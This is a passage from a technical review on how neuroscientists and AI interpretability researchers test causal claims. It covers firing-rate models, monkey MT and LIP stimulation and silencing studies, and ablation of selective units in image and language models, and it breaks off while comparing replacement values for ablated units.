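Defenders of rates have tried to derive a rate model from the behaviour of spiking neurons. Brette, a critic, traces this work to an exchange in the 1990s. Softky and Koch noted that a typical excitatory cell in the cortex has about 10,000 synapses, the junctions through which it receives spikes. If the cell adds up that many independent inputs, random variation should nearly cancel and the cell should fire at regular intervals. But cortical neurons fire irregularly, so Softky and Koch inferred that these neurons respond to nearly simultaneous spikes instead of adding up all their inputs.

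A rough calculation supports this argument. If each of 10,000 inputs fires five times a second, about 1,000 spikes arrive every 20 milliseconds. For independent random spikes, the standard deviation of that count is √1,000, or about 32. The total input therefore varies by only about 3%.

Shadlen and Newsome replied that irregular firing is possible if the average total input is too weak to make the neuron fire. This can happen when excitation and inhibition nearly balance. If 500 of the 1,000 spikes each add one unit and the other 500 each subtract one, the mean total is zero, but its standard deviation is about 32. The neuron then fires only when a chance fluctuation carries the total over the threshold. In this fluctuation-driven regime, a neuron can add up its inputs, fire irregularly and still have an output rate that depends only on its input rates.

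Brette accepts this result for a single neuron with independent inputs and cites recordings in which a neuron's voltage usually stays well below the threshold. Gansel is more critical, arguing that Shadlen and Newsome's model predicts a bell-shaped distribution of voltages with only small fluctuations, whereas recordings from living animals show quiet periods separated by large, brief excursions. This pattern would be expected if many input spikes arrived together. The recordings differ, and the animal's state probably matters. Brette attributes some of the differences to neurons alternating between active and quiet periods under anaesthesia.

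Brunel and others extended the derivation from single neurons to networks. In a network of similar neurons, the inputs to each neuron are the outputs of others. The theorist assumes that every neuron fires at rate r, calculates the output rate F(r) that such inputs would produce, and looks for a value at which

r = F(r)

Physicists use this kind of calculation, a mean-field derivation, for systems with many particles. It has also described networks whose firing rate rises and falls rhythmically. The theorists assumed that each neuron has a lot of independent noise and that connections are random and sparse, so two neurons rarely share many inputs or targets. Simulations depart from the theory as connections become more common. Brette objects that real cortical neurons often connect strongly with their neighbours, connect in both directions and form clusters. The work still shows that a rate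 can be a sufficient variable in some networks of spiking neurons, but whether cortex is close enough to those networks is an empirical question.

### A correlation of one in ten thousand

Brette supports his doubts with an estimate. If a neuron has N excitatory inputs and fires at about the same rate as each of them, it produces about one spike for every N it receives. The correlation between any one input and the output should therefore be about 1/N. With N = 10,000, this is 0.0001, far smaller than the values experimenters usually treat as zero.

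Such a small correlation can matter because there are so many pairs. Suppose a neuron adds up N inputs, each with variance σ², and every pair has correlation c. The variance of the total is

Nσ² + N(N − 1)cσ² = Nσ²[1 + (N − 1)c]

If c is 0, the term in brackets is 1. If c is 0.0001 and N is 10,000, the term is almost exactly 2, so the correlation almost exactly doubles the variance, although every input rate and the average total stay the same.

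For a neuron in the fluctuation-driven regime, the variance of its total input largely determines how often it fires. Suppose the total is normally distributed and the threshold lies two standard deviations above the mean. The total then exceeds the threshold 2.3% of the time. Doubling the variance makes the standard deviation 41% larger, which puts the threshold only 1.41 standard deviations above the mean, and the total exceeds it 7.9% of the time. Neurons are therefore most sensitive to correlations among their inputs in the same regime that Shadlen and Newsome used to explain irregular firing.

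Experimenters would find it very hard to measure a correlation this small in one pair of neurons. The typical error of an estimate from n independent observations is about 1/√n, so reducing it to 0.0001 takes 100 million observations. At 20 milliseconds each, that is 23 days of continuous recording.

Later theorists found that correlations can cancel even in a densely connected network of N neurons if inhibition closely follows excitation. The average correlation is then about 1/N, and one group described such neurons as "effectively independent". Brette replies that individual pairs have much larger correlations, about 1/√N (0.01 for N = 10,000), which cancel in the average only because some are positive and others negative. They would not cancel for a neuron whose inputs come mostly from a positively correlated part of the network.

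The estimate shows that theorists cannot just assume independent inputs, but it does not rule out every rate model. If the rates and the wiring together determine the correlations, the rates also determine the variance and hence the output, though the function f is more complicated. A rate model fails when the correlations can change while the rates stay the same, as in the shuffling example. Gansel cites experiments in many brain areas in which precise spike timing varies with the stimulus, the animal's behaviour or its internal state. These experiments make it plausible that correlations can change while rates stay the same, but they are only recordings. Spike timing could vary with a stimulus without being a cause, for the same reason that a rate could.

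### Bursts with the same spike count

Experiments on synapses offer a more direct test because an experimenter can deliver the same number of spikes in different patterns. In *Silences, Spikes and Bursts*, Naud, Friedenberger and Toth (2023) review evidence that bursts, rapid groups of spikes, trigger mechanisms that the same number of isolated spikes do not. They suggest defining a burst in the hippocampus and cortex as more than three spikes at over 100 per second.

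At some synapses, a burst of six to eight rapid spikes can change the effect of each spike on the receiving neuron by up to a factor of six. The firing pattern may also determine whether a synapse strengthens or weakens. In the hippocampus and cortex, pairing input with bursts in the receiving neuron tends to strengthen the synapse, while pairing it with isolated spikes tends to weaken it. Such a reversal fails the same-average test as clearly as the opposite effects of the two kinds of cholesterol do.

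Naud and colleagues also explain why recordings may fail to reveal the importance of bursts. In some neurons, one set of inputs determines how many events occur per second, e, and another set determines the proportion p of those events that are bursts. If each burst has n spikes and every other event is a single spike, the firing rate is

e(1 − p) + nep = e[1 + (n − 1)p]

If a neuron produces 10 events per second, of which 20% are bursts of four spikes and the rest are single spikes, its mean rate is 16 spikes per second. The rate is the same if it fires 16 single spikes per second and no bursts. Over a long recording, however, the rate is strongly correlated with the number of bursts, so it can appear to describe the neuron well. Some synapses also show no dependence on spike frequency, so the spike count may be sufficient to predict a neuron's effect on one target but not on another.

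### Stimulating area MT

Some of the best evidence that selective neurons influence behaviour comes from the middle temporal area (MT), a region of the visual cortex. MT neurons respond to visual motion, and each fires most for motion in its preferred direction. Neighbouring neurons tend to prefer similar directions, so an electrode can excite a group of them together.

Salzman, Murasugi and colleagues (1992), in *Microstimulation in visual area MT*, trained rhesus monkeys to judge the direction of motion in a display where a fraction of the dots moved in one direction and the rest jumped about at random. The experimenters passed a small current through an electrode in MT to test whether activity there affected the judgement. The motion was close to the limit of what the monkeys could see, so even a modest influence on the neurons should be visible in the monkeys' choices.

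The stimulation shifted the monkeys' judgements towards the neurons' preferred direction. Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) combine this result with two others from the same research programme. Chemical damage to MT impaired the monkeys' judgements, and individual MT neurons were sensitive enough to weak motion to account for the monkeys' performance.

Later experiments extended the result. *Perceptual “Read-Out” of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT* tests, at 102 sites in three monkeys, whether the effect of stimulation on judgements of direction depends on how strongly the site responds to depth. Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) found that stimulation sped up decisions for the preferred direction and slowed decisions for the opposite one. This fits a process in which the monkey's brain compares accumulating evidence for the two directions.

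In these experiments, the experimenters measured each site's preferred direction beforehand and correctly predicted which way the judgements would move. This is good evidence that MT affects the judgements and that later parts of the brain treat activity at the site as a sign of motion in that direction. It doesn't establish that firing rate is the relevant variable, because each pulse of current makes many nearby neurons fire at about the same moment, which alters the timing of their spikes as well as their number.

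The match between a site's selectivity and the effect of stimulating it is also less reliable in other areas. Cicmil and Krug describe a study of patients with epilepsy in which electrodes stimulated sites that responded selectively to faces. At two-thirds of the sites, patients either had hallucinations involving faces or briefly had trouble naming familiar ones. In another study, stimulation over a well-known face area produced either nothing or a simple spot of light. Surface electrodes affect a large and poorly controlled volume of tissue, which may explain part of the difference.

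### Silencing MT and LIP

If differences in average activity were a good guide to causal importance, a decision should depend most on the neurons whose activity is most strongly related to it. Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* by comparing MT with the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region linked to planning eye movements. Two monkeys judged the direction of a moving pattern and reported it by looking at one of two targets.

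In MT, firing rates rose sharply when motion began and stayed high. In LIP, the average rate looked like a running total of the evidence. It rose gradually when the motion favoured a target in the part of the visual field the neuron responded to, and it rose faster for stronger motion.

The experimenters also calculated choice probability, which measures how well a neuron's activity predicts the animal's choice when the stimulus is the same. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect prediction. The mean was 0.54 for 90 MT neurons and 0.70 for 96 LIP neurons, so by this measure LIP activity was much more closely related to the decision.

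They then injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, next to electrodes so they could check that the neurons had stopped firing. They estimated that the drug silenced tissue up to about 2.5 mm away.

| Area silenced | Sessions | Mean choice probability before | Loss of sensitivity to motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT | 6 | 0.54 | 68.5% |
| LIP | 21 | 0.70 | 3.7%, not statistically significant |

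With MT silenced, performance recovered when the experimenters moved the stimulus out of the affected part of the visual field, so the drug had not simply made the monkeys less alert. Silencing LIP hardly changed the balance between the two choices either. LIP activity was more strongly related to choices than MT activity was, yet silencing LIP affected choices far less.

One explanation is that LIP receives signals about a decision formed in other areas. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* describes a way to look for such signals in MT and V4, another visual area. The study measures choice probability from local electrical fields before and after silencing the spikes at the same site. Any relation to the choice that remains after silencing must have a source other than local spiking.

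Another explanation is that other neurons took over from LIP. Katz and colleagues looked for signs of this within and across sessions and found none. In six further sessions, they put both targets in the part of the visual field that the silenced LIP served, to reduce any help from the other side of the brain. Performance still did not clearly change. But in a different task, in which the monkeys freely chose between two remembered targets, the drug made them look less often at the one on the affected side.

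### Compensation in LIP

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) thought that the earlier experiments had silenced too little of LIP and had missed a temporary effect. In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, they mapped the LIP neurons that stay active while a monkey plans an eye movement, then silenced a volume about 1.5 times as large as in the study by Katz and colleagues. Two of the four monkeys judged motion, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first.

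In the first 100 trials of the first session, all four monkeys chose the target on the side opposite the silenced LIP less often than before. In sessions with a clear initial bias, they were right on about 60% of trials when that target was correct, compared with 80 to 100% when the other target was correct. The bias faded over a few hundred trials and was nearly gone by trial 500. It became weaker over sessions in the three monkeys that received muscimol. In the fourth monkey, the experimenters used a genetic method that makes neurons sensitive to a drug, and they varied the dose. This monkey's bias increased with dose, but they found no effect of session number.

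The silenced neurons did not recover during a session, so something else must have compensated. Two of the monkeys still preferred treats on the unaffected side when tested at the end, which suggests that the compensation was specific to the decision task. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* describes two studies in which brain scans showed more activity in connected areas on both sides of the brain when LIP was silenced on one side. The compensation may come from these areas. In one of the studies, the extra activity appeared when monkeys chose the target they now tended to avoid. This activity is a difference in averages, so the scans alone can't show that those areas produced the choices.

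Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that a cause need not be necessary for its effect, and that a null result from silencing a brain region doesn't rule out a causal role for that region. Citing earlier work, they also warn that when silencing a region does have an effect, the region may not perform the function itself. Silencing it may have disturbed another region that depends on it.

Their results are hard to reconcile with the view that LIP has no effect on such decisions, but they do not establish what it contributes. The consistent effect was a bias towards one side, as if the monkey had come to expect that side to be correct. Effects on sensitivity to the evidence varied between monkeys. If the brain needs LIP to accumulate evidence, disrupting it should arguably affect sensitivity, though the intact LIP on the other side could have preserved it. The two experiments also used different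 displays, and Jeurissen and colleagues suggest that the conspicuous moving elements in the earlier one may have discouraged monkeys from accumulating evidence over time, which would have reduced LIP's role.

Stimulation experiments have not settled the question either. In an earlier experiment, stimulating LIP slightly biased choices in one direction and changed response times accordingly. Katz and colleagues object that the current may have activated connected areas through nerve fibres.

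### Ramps, steps and single trials

The average LIP response rises smoothly during a decision, but the rate on each trial may not. In 2015, Latimer and others proposed that the average hides sudden steps that occur at different times on different trials, and other researchers have disputed this. The question matters because a smooth rise resembles a running total of evidence, and theories of decision-making have shaped how researchers interpret LIP. In *The Role of the Lateral Intraparietal Area*, Huk, Katz and Yates (2017) describe how recordings inform ideas about cognition, which then affect how researchers interpret recordings.

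Suppose a neuron's rate goes from 20 to 40 spikes per second within one second. In the ramp model, the rate after t seconds is 20 + 20t on every trial. In the step model, the rate jumps from 20 to 40 at a random time, with all times in that second equally likely. After t seconds, the rate has jumped on a proportion t of trials, so the average across trials is also 20 + 20t.

The two models would lead to different response times even though they have the same average rate. If the animal acts as soon as the rate reaches 35, it acts at 0.75 seconds on every trial in the ramp model. In the step model, it acts when the jump occurs, which is at 0.5 seconds on average but can be at any time in the second.

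The two models are hard to tell apart using spikes. In a 50-millisecond window halfway through a trial, both predict 1.5 spikes on average. If spikes are random events at the current rate, the variance of the count is 1.5 for ramps and 1.75 for steps. Other things can produce the same small excess. For instance, if ramps accumulate noisy evidence, their slopes will vary from trial to trial, which adds variance to the count.

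Recording many neurons at once helps, but it shifts the question from single neurons to the population. If 100 neurons all jump together, their combined activity also jumps on each trial rather than ramping. If they jump independently, their average rate on one trial rises almost smoothly, with a standard deviation of only 1 spike per second at the halfway point. The ramp would then be an average over neurons that has a value on each trial, and downstream neurons could respond to it, though it would still describe any one neuron poorly.

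Even a real ramp in LIP would not have a fixed effect. In *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, experimenters silenced the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps control eye movements. The average LIP rate just before the decision ended rose 28%, from 20.6 to 26.4, and took longer to build up. The experimenters inferred that the mechanism that ends a decision lies downstream of LIP. The same LIP rate may therefore end a decision or not, depending on the state of the colliculus.

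Averages over trials can also hide how an intervention works. In *Linking neural population formatting to function*, Ruff, Markman and colleagues (2025) stimulated MT and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area involved in decisions and expectations of reward. Two monkeys reported the direction of motion by looking at a point on a ring, and the ring's colours changed how much juice they could earn for some answers. Activity in both areas contained information about motion and reward. MT represented the two separately, while the prefrontal cortex combined them.

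The experimenters stimulated through one electrode at a time on randomly chosen trials. When they stimulated MT, the monkeys' answers lay between the true direction and the direction that the site preferred. When they stimulated the prefrontal cortex, the monkeys reported the true direction on some trials and the site's preferred direction on others, but never one in between. Suppose the true direction is 0° and the preferred one is 90°. If the answers are all 45° for MT and evenly divided between 0° and 90° for the prefrontal cortex, both have a mean of 45°, so a researcher who looked only at the mean would miss the difference. Weakening the motion increased the effects of stimulation but did not remove this difference between the areas.

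### Brains and artificial networks

Ruff and colleagues had predicted both patterns using an artificial network. They trained one part of it to represent motion and reward separately, as in MT, and another to combine them, as in the prefrontal cortex. They then activated units in each part and saw how the network's answers changed. They used the network only to generate hypotheses and do not claim that it works like a brain. It let them try interventions before performing them on monkeys, where interventions are far less precise.

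An electrode cannot set one neuron to a chosen value without affecting its neighbours. Nejatbakhsh, Fumarola and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the effect of micro-stimulation on macaque prefrontal activity*, placed 96 electrodes in a 4 mm square of a monkey's prefrontal cortex, each recording from a cluster of neurons. They sent a weak current through one electrode for 120 milliseconds and compared activity before and after at all the others. The effect generally shrank with distance, but some distant clusters changed strongly, and which ones changed depended on where they stimulated. Any effect on behaviour could have come through many of these neurons.

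In an artificial network, an experimenter can set the activity of a single hidden unit and rerun the same input. A neuroscientist can repeat the stimulus but not the state of the animal's brain, and so usually estimates an effect by averaging over many trials. Weichwald and Peters count the shortage of data from interventions among the main obstacles to causal inference in neuroscience, but researchers who have a network's weights do not face that shortage.

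Networks also compensate differently from brains. Jeurissen's monkeys learned to do without LIP, but a network with fixed weights cannot learn to do without a unit over hundreds of test inputs. Other units may still make up for the missing unit within a single run.

For the dispute over firing rates, the main difference between neurons and hidden units is what they transmit. A neuron sends spikes, from which an observer calculates a rate, whereas a hidden unit sends the activation itself, which the receiving units use directly. Brette's objection therefore doesn't apply to a unit's activation on a particular input, even though researchers often compare activations to firing rates.

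The same objection applies when a researcher averages activations over inputs. Suppose two hidden units each output 1 on half of the inputs in a class and 0 on the rest, so that both have a class mean of 0.5, and a later unit computes max(0, a₁ + a₂ − 1). The later unit's mean is 0.5 if the two are active on the same inputs, 0.25 if they are active independently, and 0 if they are never active together, as with the neuron with two inputs. A researcher can also carry out Brette's shuffle on the network by leaving a₁ unchanged and giving a₂, on each input, the value it had on another input drawn at random from the class. If the units were originally active on the same inputs, this halves the later unit's mean but leaves both class means at 0.5.

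## What a unit's average activity predicts about removing it

A large language model can have hundreds of thousands of hidden units, too many for most researchers to test individually. They can save work by ranking units by the difference in mean activity between two classes of input and removing only the top ones. This assumes that the larger a unit's difference, the more its removal will harm the network's performance. Experimenters have been testing that assumption since at least 2018, first in image classifiers and more recently in language models.

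### The selectivity index

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, took a measure of selectivity from neuroscience. They averaged each unit's activation over the test images of each class. If μ_max is the highest class mean and μ_rest is the mean over all the other classes, then

selectivity index = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

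Activations in the hidden layers could not be negative, so the index runs from 0, for a unit with the same mean for every class, to 1, for a unit that is active for only one class. A unit that averages 6 on pictures of dogs and 2 on everything else has an index of (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5.

The division removes the scale of the activity, so a unit that averages 0.06 on dogs and 0.02 on everything else also has an index of 0.5. The averaging removes the variation within a class, so a unit that outputs 6 for every dog has the same average as one that outputs 60 for one dog in ten and 0 for the rest. The index also doesn't depend on the unit's outgoing weights, so a unit can have any index and still have no effect if those weights are all zero.

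The index also loses information by pooling all the classes except one. With ten equally common classes, a unit that outputs 1 for one class and 0 for the rest has an index of 1. A unit that outputs 1 for five classes and 0 for the other five has an index of only 0.38, although it carries about twice as much information about the class (1 bit, compared with 0.47). Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that a unit with a little information about every class would score low. They therefore repeated their analysis with mutual information, which counts information about all the classes, and got similar results.

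### Removing selective units from image networks

Morcos and colleagues set units to zero one at a time and measured how much the network's loss increased. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and this increase was 0.095, where 1 would mean the two rankings agree perfectly. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing a more selective unit tended to increase the loss less.

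Depth may account for part of that negative correlation. Selectivity increased from layer to layer, while removing units from early layers did more damage, so pooling the layers would produce a negative correlation even if selectivity made no difference within any of them. When Morcos and colleagues calculated the correlation for each layer separately, the negative relationship came mostly from the early layers and the later ones showed none, so high selectivity did not identify the important units in either group.

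Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, objected that overall performance is a poor measure of a specialised unit's effect. Their network sorted photographs into 365 kinds of places, and one of its units responded to beds. Zeroing that unit reduced overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 points for bedrooms. A 23-point drop in one class out of 365 lowers overall accuracy by 0.06 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, zeroing the unit lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one class.

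Like Morcos and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues found that removing highly selective units reduced overall accuracy less than removing other units did, but reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more. The largest of 365 per-class drops in accuracy will usually be above zero by chance, so for comparison they also removed random combinations of units. This reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class less than removing single units did.

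Selectivity also partly predicts which class will be harmed most when a unit is removed. A simple classifier given a unit's selectivity for every class identified the right one for 38% of units, in networks it had not been trained on. A random guess among 365 classes would be right about 0.3% of the time. A researcher who relied on class means would therefore do much better than chance, but would still be wrong about most units.

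### Training networks to be less selective

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, changed selectivity itself. They added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification loss − α × (mean selectivity index of the units)

A negative α penalises selectivity, and a positive α rewards it. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the penalty reduced mean selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 with no loss of test accuracy. Reducing selectivity by a factor of about 20, almost to zero, changed accuracy by about 2%. In a second type of network, a tenfold reduction lowered accuracy by about 1%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy far more, to about 30% at α = 5.

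Selective units may still matter in a network despite this result, because removing units and training against selectivity test different things. Removing a unit tests whether a finished network depends on it, with every weight fixed. A penalty during training can change all the weights, so it tests whether a network can learn the task another way. The bed unit can therefore matter to one network even if another learns the task without any such unit. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) makes the converse point, that removing single units can't show whether having selective units is beneficial.

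A network could also satisfy the penalty without losing any information. If a unit outputs 4 for cats and 0 for everything else, its index is 1. If training adds 20 to both values, the index falls to 4/44, or 0.09, and the next layer can subtract the 20. Training could also spread the difference between classes across combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos checked for these possibilities with canonical correlation analysis, which compares two layers while ignoring constant offsets and reversible linear mixing. The penalised networks differed more from ordinary networks than from one another, so the penalty had done more than shift or mix the units' outputs. Such changes could still explain some of the fall in the index, and Leavitt and Morcos caution that they used only one dataset.

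### Sorting units by selectivity and magnitude

In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) suspected that earlier studies had found weak relationships because they sorted units by selectivity alone. Hayne and colleagues therefore also sorted units by magnitude, a unit's average activation over all the images. They studied four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used 2,500 images from 50 classes for AlexNet, and 8 classes for VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101.

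Hayne and colleagues took each class in turn as the target and treated each layer separately. For every unit, they calculated the mean activation for the target class and the mean for a random subset of other classes. They measured selectivity as the difference between the two means, without the division in the index above. They sorted the units of a layer into four equal strips by selectivity, then divided each strip into four equal groups by magnitude, which produced a 4 × 4 grid. The bottom strip held the units that were more active for other classes than for the target.

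They then set all the units in one group to zero and recorded how far the correct class fell in the network's ranking of possible answers. If "bookcase" was the top answer before and the fortieth afterwards, the rank deficit for that image was 39. A group's score was its average rank deficit over images of the target class.

In all four networks, the group with the highest selectivity and the highest magnitude had the largest average deficit. In AlexNet and VGG16, few other groups had much effect. The top group's deficit was usually far larger than its neighbours', so the effect did not increase smoothly across the grid. The effect also varied widely between classes. Zeroing the top group in AlexNet's third convolutional layer pushed bookcases down by nearly 300 places, but no group in any layer pushed juncos (small birds) down by more than 60. In ResNet101 and MobileNetV2, other groups also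 had an effect, and in MobileNetV2 these were mainly groups with high magnitude.

Hayne and colleagues compared these results with linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the class from a weighted sum of a group's activations. Probes did well on units selective for the target and also on units selective against it, because a unit that becomes less active for bookcases is as useful to a probe as one that becomes more active. Yet zeroing the units selective against the target did not impair the network's recognition of it. A researcher who used probes to decide which units matter would therefore have picked many whose removal had no such effect.

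The grid only partly separates magnitude from selectivity. Two units in the top strip may both average 0 for other classes, while one averages 10 for the target and the other averages 2. The first has both higher magnitude and higher selectivity, since its difference between classes is 10 rather than 2. Dividing the strip by magnitude therefore partly sorts it by selectivity again, and removing the top group may do the most damage only because that group contains the most selective units.

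### How far zero is from normal

Another problem with setting a unit to zero is that this moves a unit with a high mean further from its normal activity than one with a low mean. Suppose two units each connect to a later unit with a weight of 1.

| | Mean for the target class | Mean for other classes | Change in the later unit's input on target images, on average, when the unit is set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
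| Unit A | 3 | 1 | −3 |
| Unit B | 13 | 11 | −13 |

Both units have a difference of 2, so Hayne and colleagues' measure gives them the same selectivity. But zeroing unit B takes an extra 10 away from the later unit on every image, whatever its class, which could easily push the later unit below its threshold. When an experimenter zeroes a whole group, such changes add up if the outgoing weights have the same sign. Hayne and colleagues averaged the rank deficit only over images of the target class, so it can't separate this general disturbance from a loss of information about bookcases.

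The distance a unit moves when it is zeroed could explain why highly active units mattered more than less active ones within the most selective strip, and why high-magnitude groups mattered in MobileNetV2. It explains less well why the direction of selectivity mattered. Zeroing a unit that averages 11 for the target and 13 for other classes moves it almost as far as unit B, but zeroing units that were selective against the target did little damage.

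Repeating the procedure with each unit set to its own mean over images of all classes would decide the matter. This would remove the unit's response to the target class while preserving its average contribution to later layers. The mean must cover all classes, because the mean for the target class would preserve that response. If the selective and highly active group still did the most damage, the distance to zero could not be the reason. If its lead over the other selective groups disappeared, the distance to zero would be the likely cause. Measuring rank deficits on images of other classes would show how much of the damage was general.

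Morcos and colleagues removed many units from networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that replacing activations with their means did more damage than replacing them with zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that the two methods gave similar results for groups of units in language models, but it chose those units by their estimated effect on the output, not their activity.

### Rankings in language models

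*Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) defines a unit's activation for a passage as its average over all tokens (words or parts of words). It then tests the units it selects by setting them to zero at almost every position.

Other rankings use how often a unit is active instead of how strongly. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) describes a common method for finding units specific to one language. The method measures how often a unit is active in each language, rescales these frequencies to add up to 1, and calculates their entropy, which is low when the activity is concentrated in one or two languages. A unit that is active on 40% of German tokens and 5% of tokens in each of French and English has shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.92 bits, compared with 1.58 bits for equal shares. A unit with frequencies of 4%, 0.5% and 0.5% gets the same score, so the method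 needs a separate filter to exclude rarely active units. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) points out that the score also depends on which languages the researcher includes.

*Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) ranks units by a score called "mean activation difference". The name can be misleading, because the score compares how often a unit is active for one emotion with its average frequency across all emotions. Two units can have the same score even if one activates ten times as strongly as the other when active.

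Several studies have tested whether such rankings predict the effect of removing units. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* tested its ranking, which compares grammatical with ungrammatical sentences, in seven language models. After changing the values of some units, it measured how often the models still preferred the grammatical sentence in new pairs. The table gives the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points.

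| Share of units | Replacement value | Top-ranked units | Random units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Zero | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| 1% | Zero | 7.61 | 1.68 |
| 5% | Zero | 15.17 | 12.72 |
| 1% | A single overall mean | 7.88 | 5.82 |

The ranking was informative for small groups, but removing random units did nearly as much damage once the groups reached 5%. Zeroing the top 1% lowered one model's score by 20.91 points and another's by only 0.76. For some types of grammatical rule, the ranking picked much the same units from two separate sets of sentences. Removing those units did no more damage than removing the units picked for rules with less consistent rankings, so a ranking can be more repeatable without being a better guide to causal importance.

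The experiment in the last row replaced a unit's activity with the mean over all units in all layers, not the unit's own mean, so it is not the test that Hayne and colleagues' result needs. In five of the models this overall mean was close to zero, so the replacement was almost the same as zeroing. The extra damage from replacing random units' activity probably came mostly from the other two models, where the replacement could move an ordinary unit far from its normal activity.

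*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) used mean ablation on units that respond to one sense of an ambiguous word such as "match" or "light". In models with up to 345 million parameters, removing these units changed the model's predictions 3 to 5 times as much as removing matched groups of other units. In models with 12 to 13 billion parameters, the ratio was only 1.2 to 2.1. The changes were small in absolute terms. Across 53 words in GPT-2, removing the units for one sense made the model worse at predicting sentences that used that sense but left its predictions for the other sense largely unchanged.

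*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) found that, as with the bed unit, a feature's selectivity was a better guide to where removing it would have an effect than to how large the effect would be. Features are weighted combinations of units that a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, extracts. The paper selected features in GPT-2 that were much more active when a particular person's name was the correct next word. Removing one of them weakened the model's preference for that name where it was correct and had almost no effect on other prompts. But with the five most selective features removed together, the model still chose the right name 98.4% of the time.

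### Ranking by activity or by estimated effect

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, compared a ranking of units by activity with a ranking by estimated effect. For the activity ranking, they took a unit's highest activation in each sentence, averaged these values separately for Chinese and English sentences, and used the difference between the two averages. For the other ranking, they multiplied a unit's activation by its gradient, the rate at which the model's loss changes as that activation changes. This product approximates the effect on the loss of setting the unit to zero. It is 0.01 for a unit with an activation of 10 and a gradient of 0.001, and 0.1 for a unit with an activation of 1 and a gradient of 0.1. Removing the second unit should therefore have about ten times the effect of removing the first, even though the second is only a tenth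 as active.

Wu and colleagues used each ranking to find units for Chinese and units for English, zeroed them, and checked whether the model got worse at one language more than the other. With the gradient ranking, removing the Chinese units hurt Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models they tested, but removing the English units hurt English significantly more in only 5. In the 9 models where they also tried the activity ranking, the effect was significant in 7 for each language. They call this a reversal of the asymmetry, but by these counts the asymmetry seems to have disappeared. With only 12 test sentences in each language, a few borderline results could change the counts. Whether the asymmetry reversed or disappeared, the two rankings would have led researchers to different conclusions about English.

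Ranking thousands of units also favours those that happened to look selective in the sample. In one model, Wu and colleagues picked the units most selective for particular concepts. On the sentences used to pick these units, the difference between their means was about 6 times the typical scatter, but on new sentences it was only about 2 times. For several concepts, the difference on new sentences was no greater than for made-up concepts. Researchers therefore need separate data for picking units and for measuring their selectivity.

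Removing a single unit from a language model may have no measurable effect for the unit's average activity to predict. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) removed individual units from a model with 250,880 of them and measured the change in loss on the model's written reasoning. The median effect was 0.000024, about a quarter of the change that rounding errors alone could produce. With effects this small, an experimenter can't check the order of single units in a ranking and can only test the ranking on groups.

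Newer methods use more of the recorded activity or do without it. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) picks units whose whole distribution of activations differs between languages. It reports that this isolates effects on particular languages better than ranking units by frequency, which suggests that the frequencies left out useful information. *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (2025) argues that strict selectivity misses units that are active in several languages but not all, and that are important for multilingual reasoning. *CRANE* (2026) counts a group of units as specific to a language only if intervening on the group harms that language more than it harms the others, regardless of how active the units are.

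## Choosing the value that replaces a unit's activity

Removing a hidden unit from a network means replacing its activation with another number, because later units still take an input from it. Different numbers can lead to different conclusions about the same unit. Most of the experiments on selectivity used zero, but there are at least three other common choices.

### Four replacement values

Let h(x) be the unit's activation on input x, f(x) the network's normal output, and f(x, c) its output on x when an experimenter sets the unit to c.

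| Method | Replacement c | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | What the network does if the unit adds nothing to later units |
| Mean ablation | E[h(X)], the unit's mean over a stated set of inputs | What it does if the unit keeps its average level but stops responding to the input |
| Resample ablation | h(X′), the unit's activation on another input X′, drawn at random | What it does if the unit responds to an unrelated input |
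| Optimal ablation | The constant c that minimises E[L(f(X, c), f(X))] | How well the rest of the network can do without information from the unit |

The loss L measures how far the altered output is from the normal one. Li and Janson (2024) proposed the fourth method, the newest of the four, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*.

Zero and mean ablation are each equivalent to a simple change in the network itself. If a later unit receives w × h(x) from the unit under study, zero ablation deletes that term, and mean ablation turns it into a constant that can be added to the later unit's bias. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) uses this equivalence to shrink a language model to the parts it needs for one task. The method deletes whole components, leaving constants in their place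 if they were tested with mean ablation, and reduces the number of parameters by up to 82.77%.

Suppose a unit outputs 10 on pictures of dogs and 0 on pictures of cats, and half of the pictures show dogs. The network's output is max(0, a − 6), where a is the unit's activation, so it is 4 for dogs and 0 for cats. The table gives the mean squared change in output under each of the four methods, both for this network and for a second network whose output is just a.

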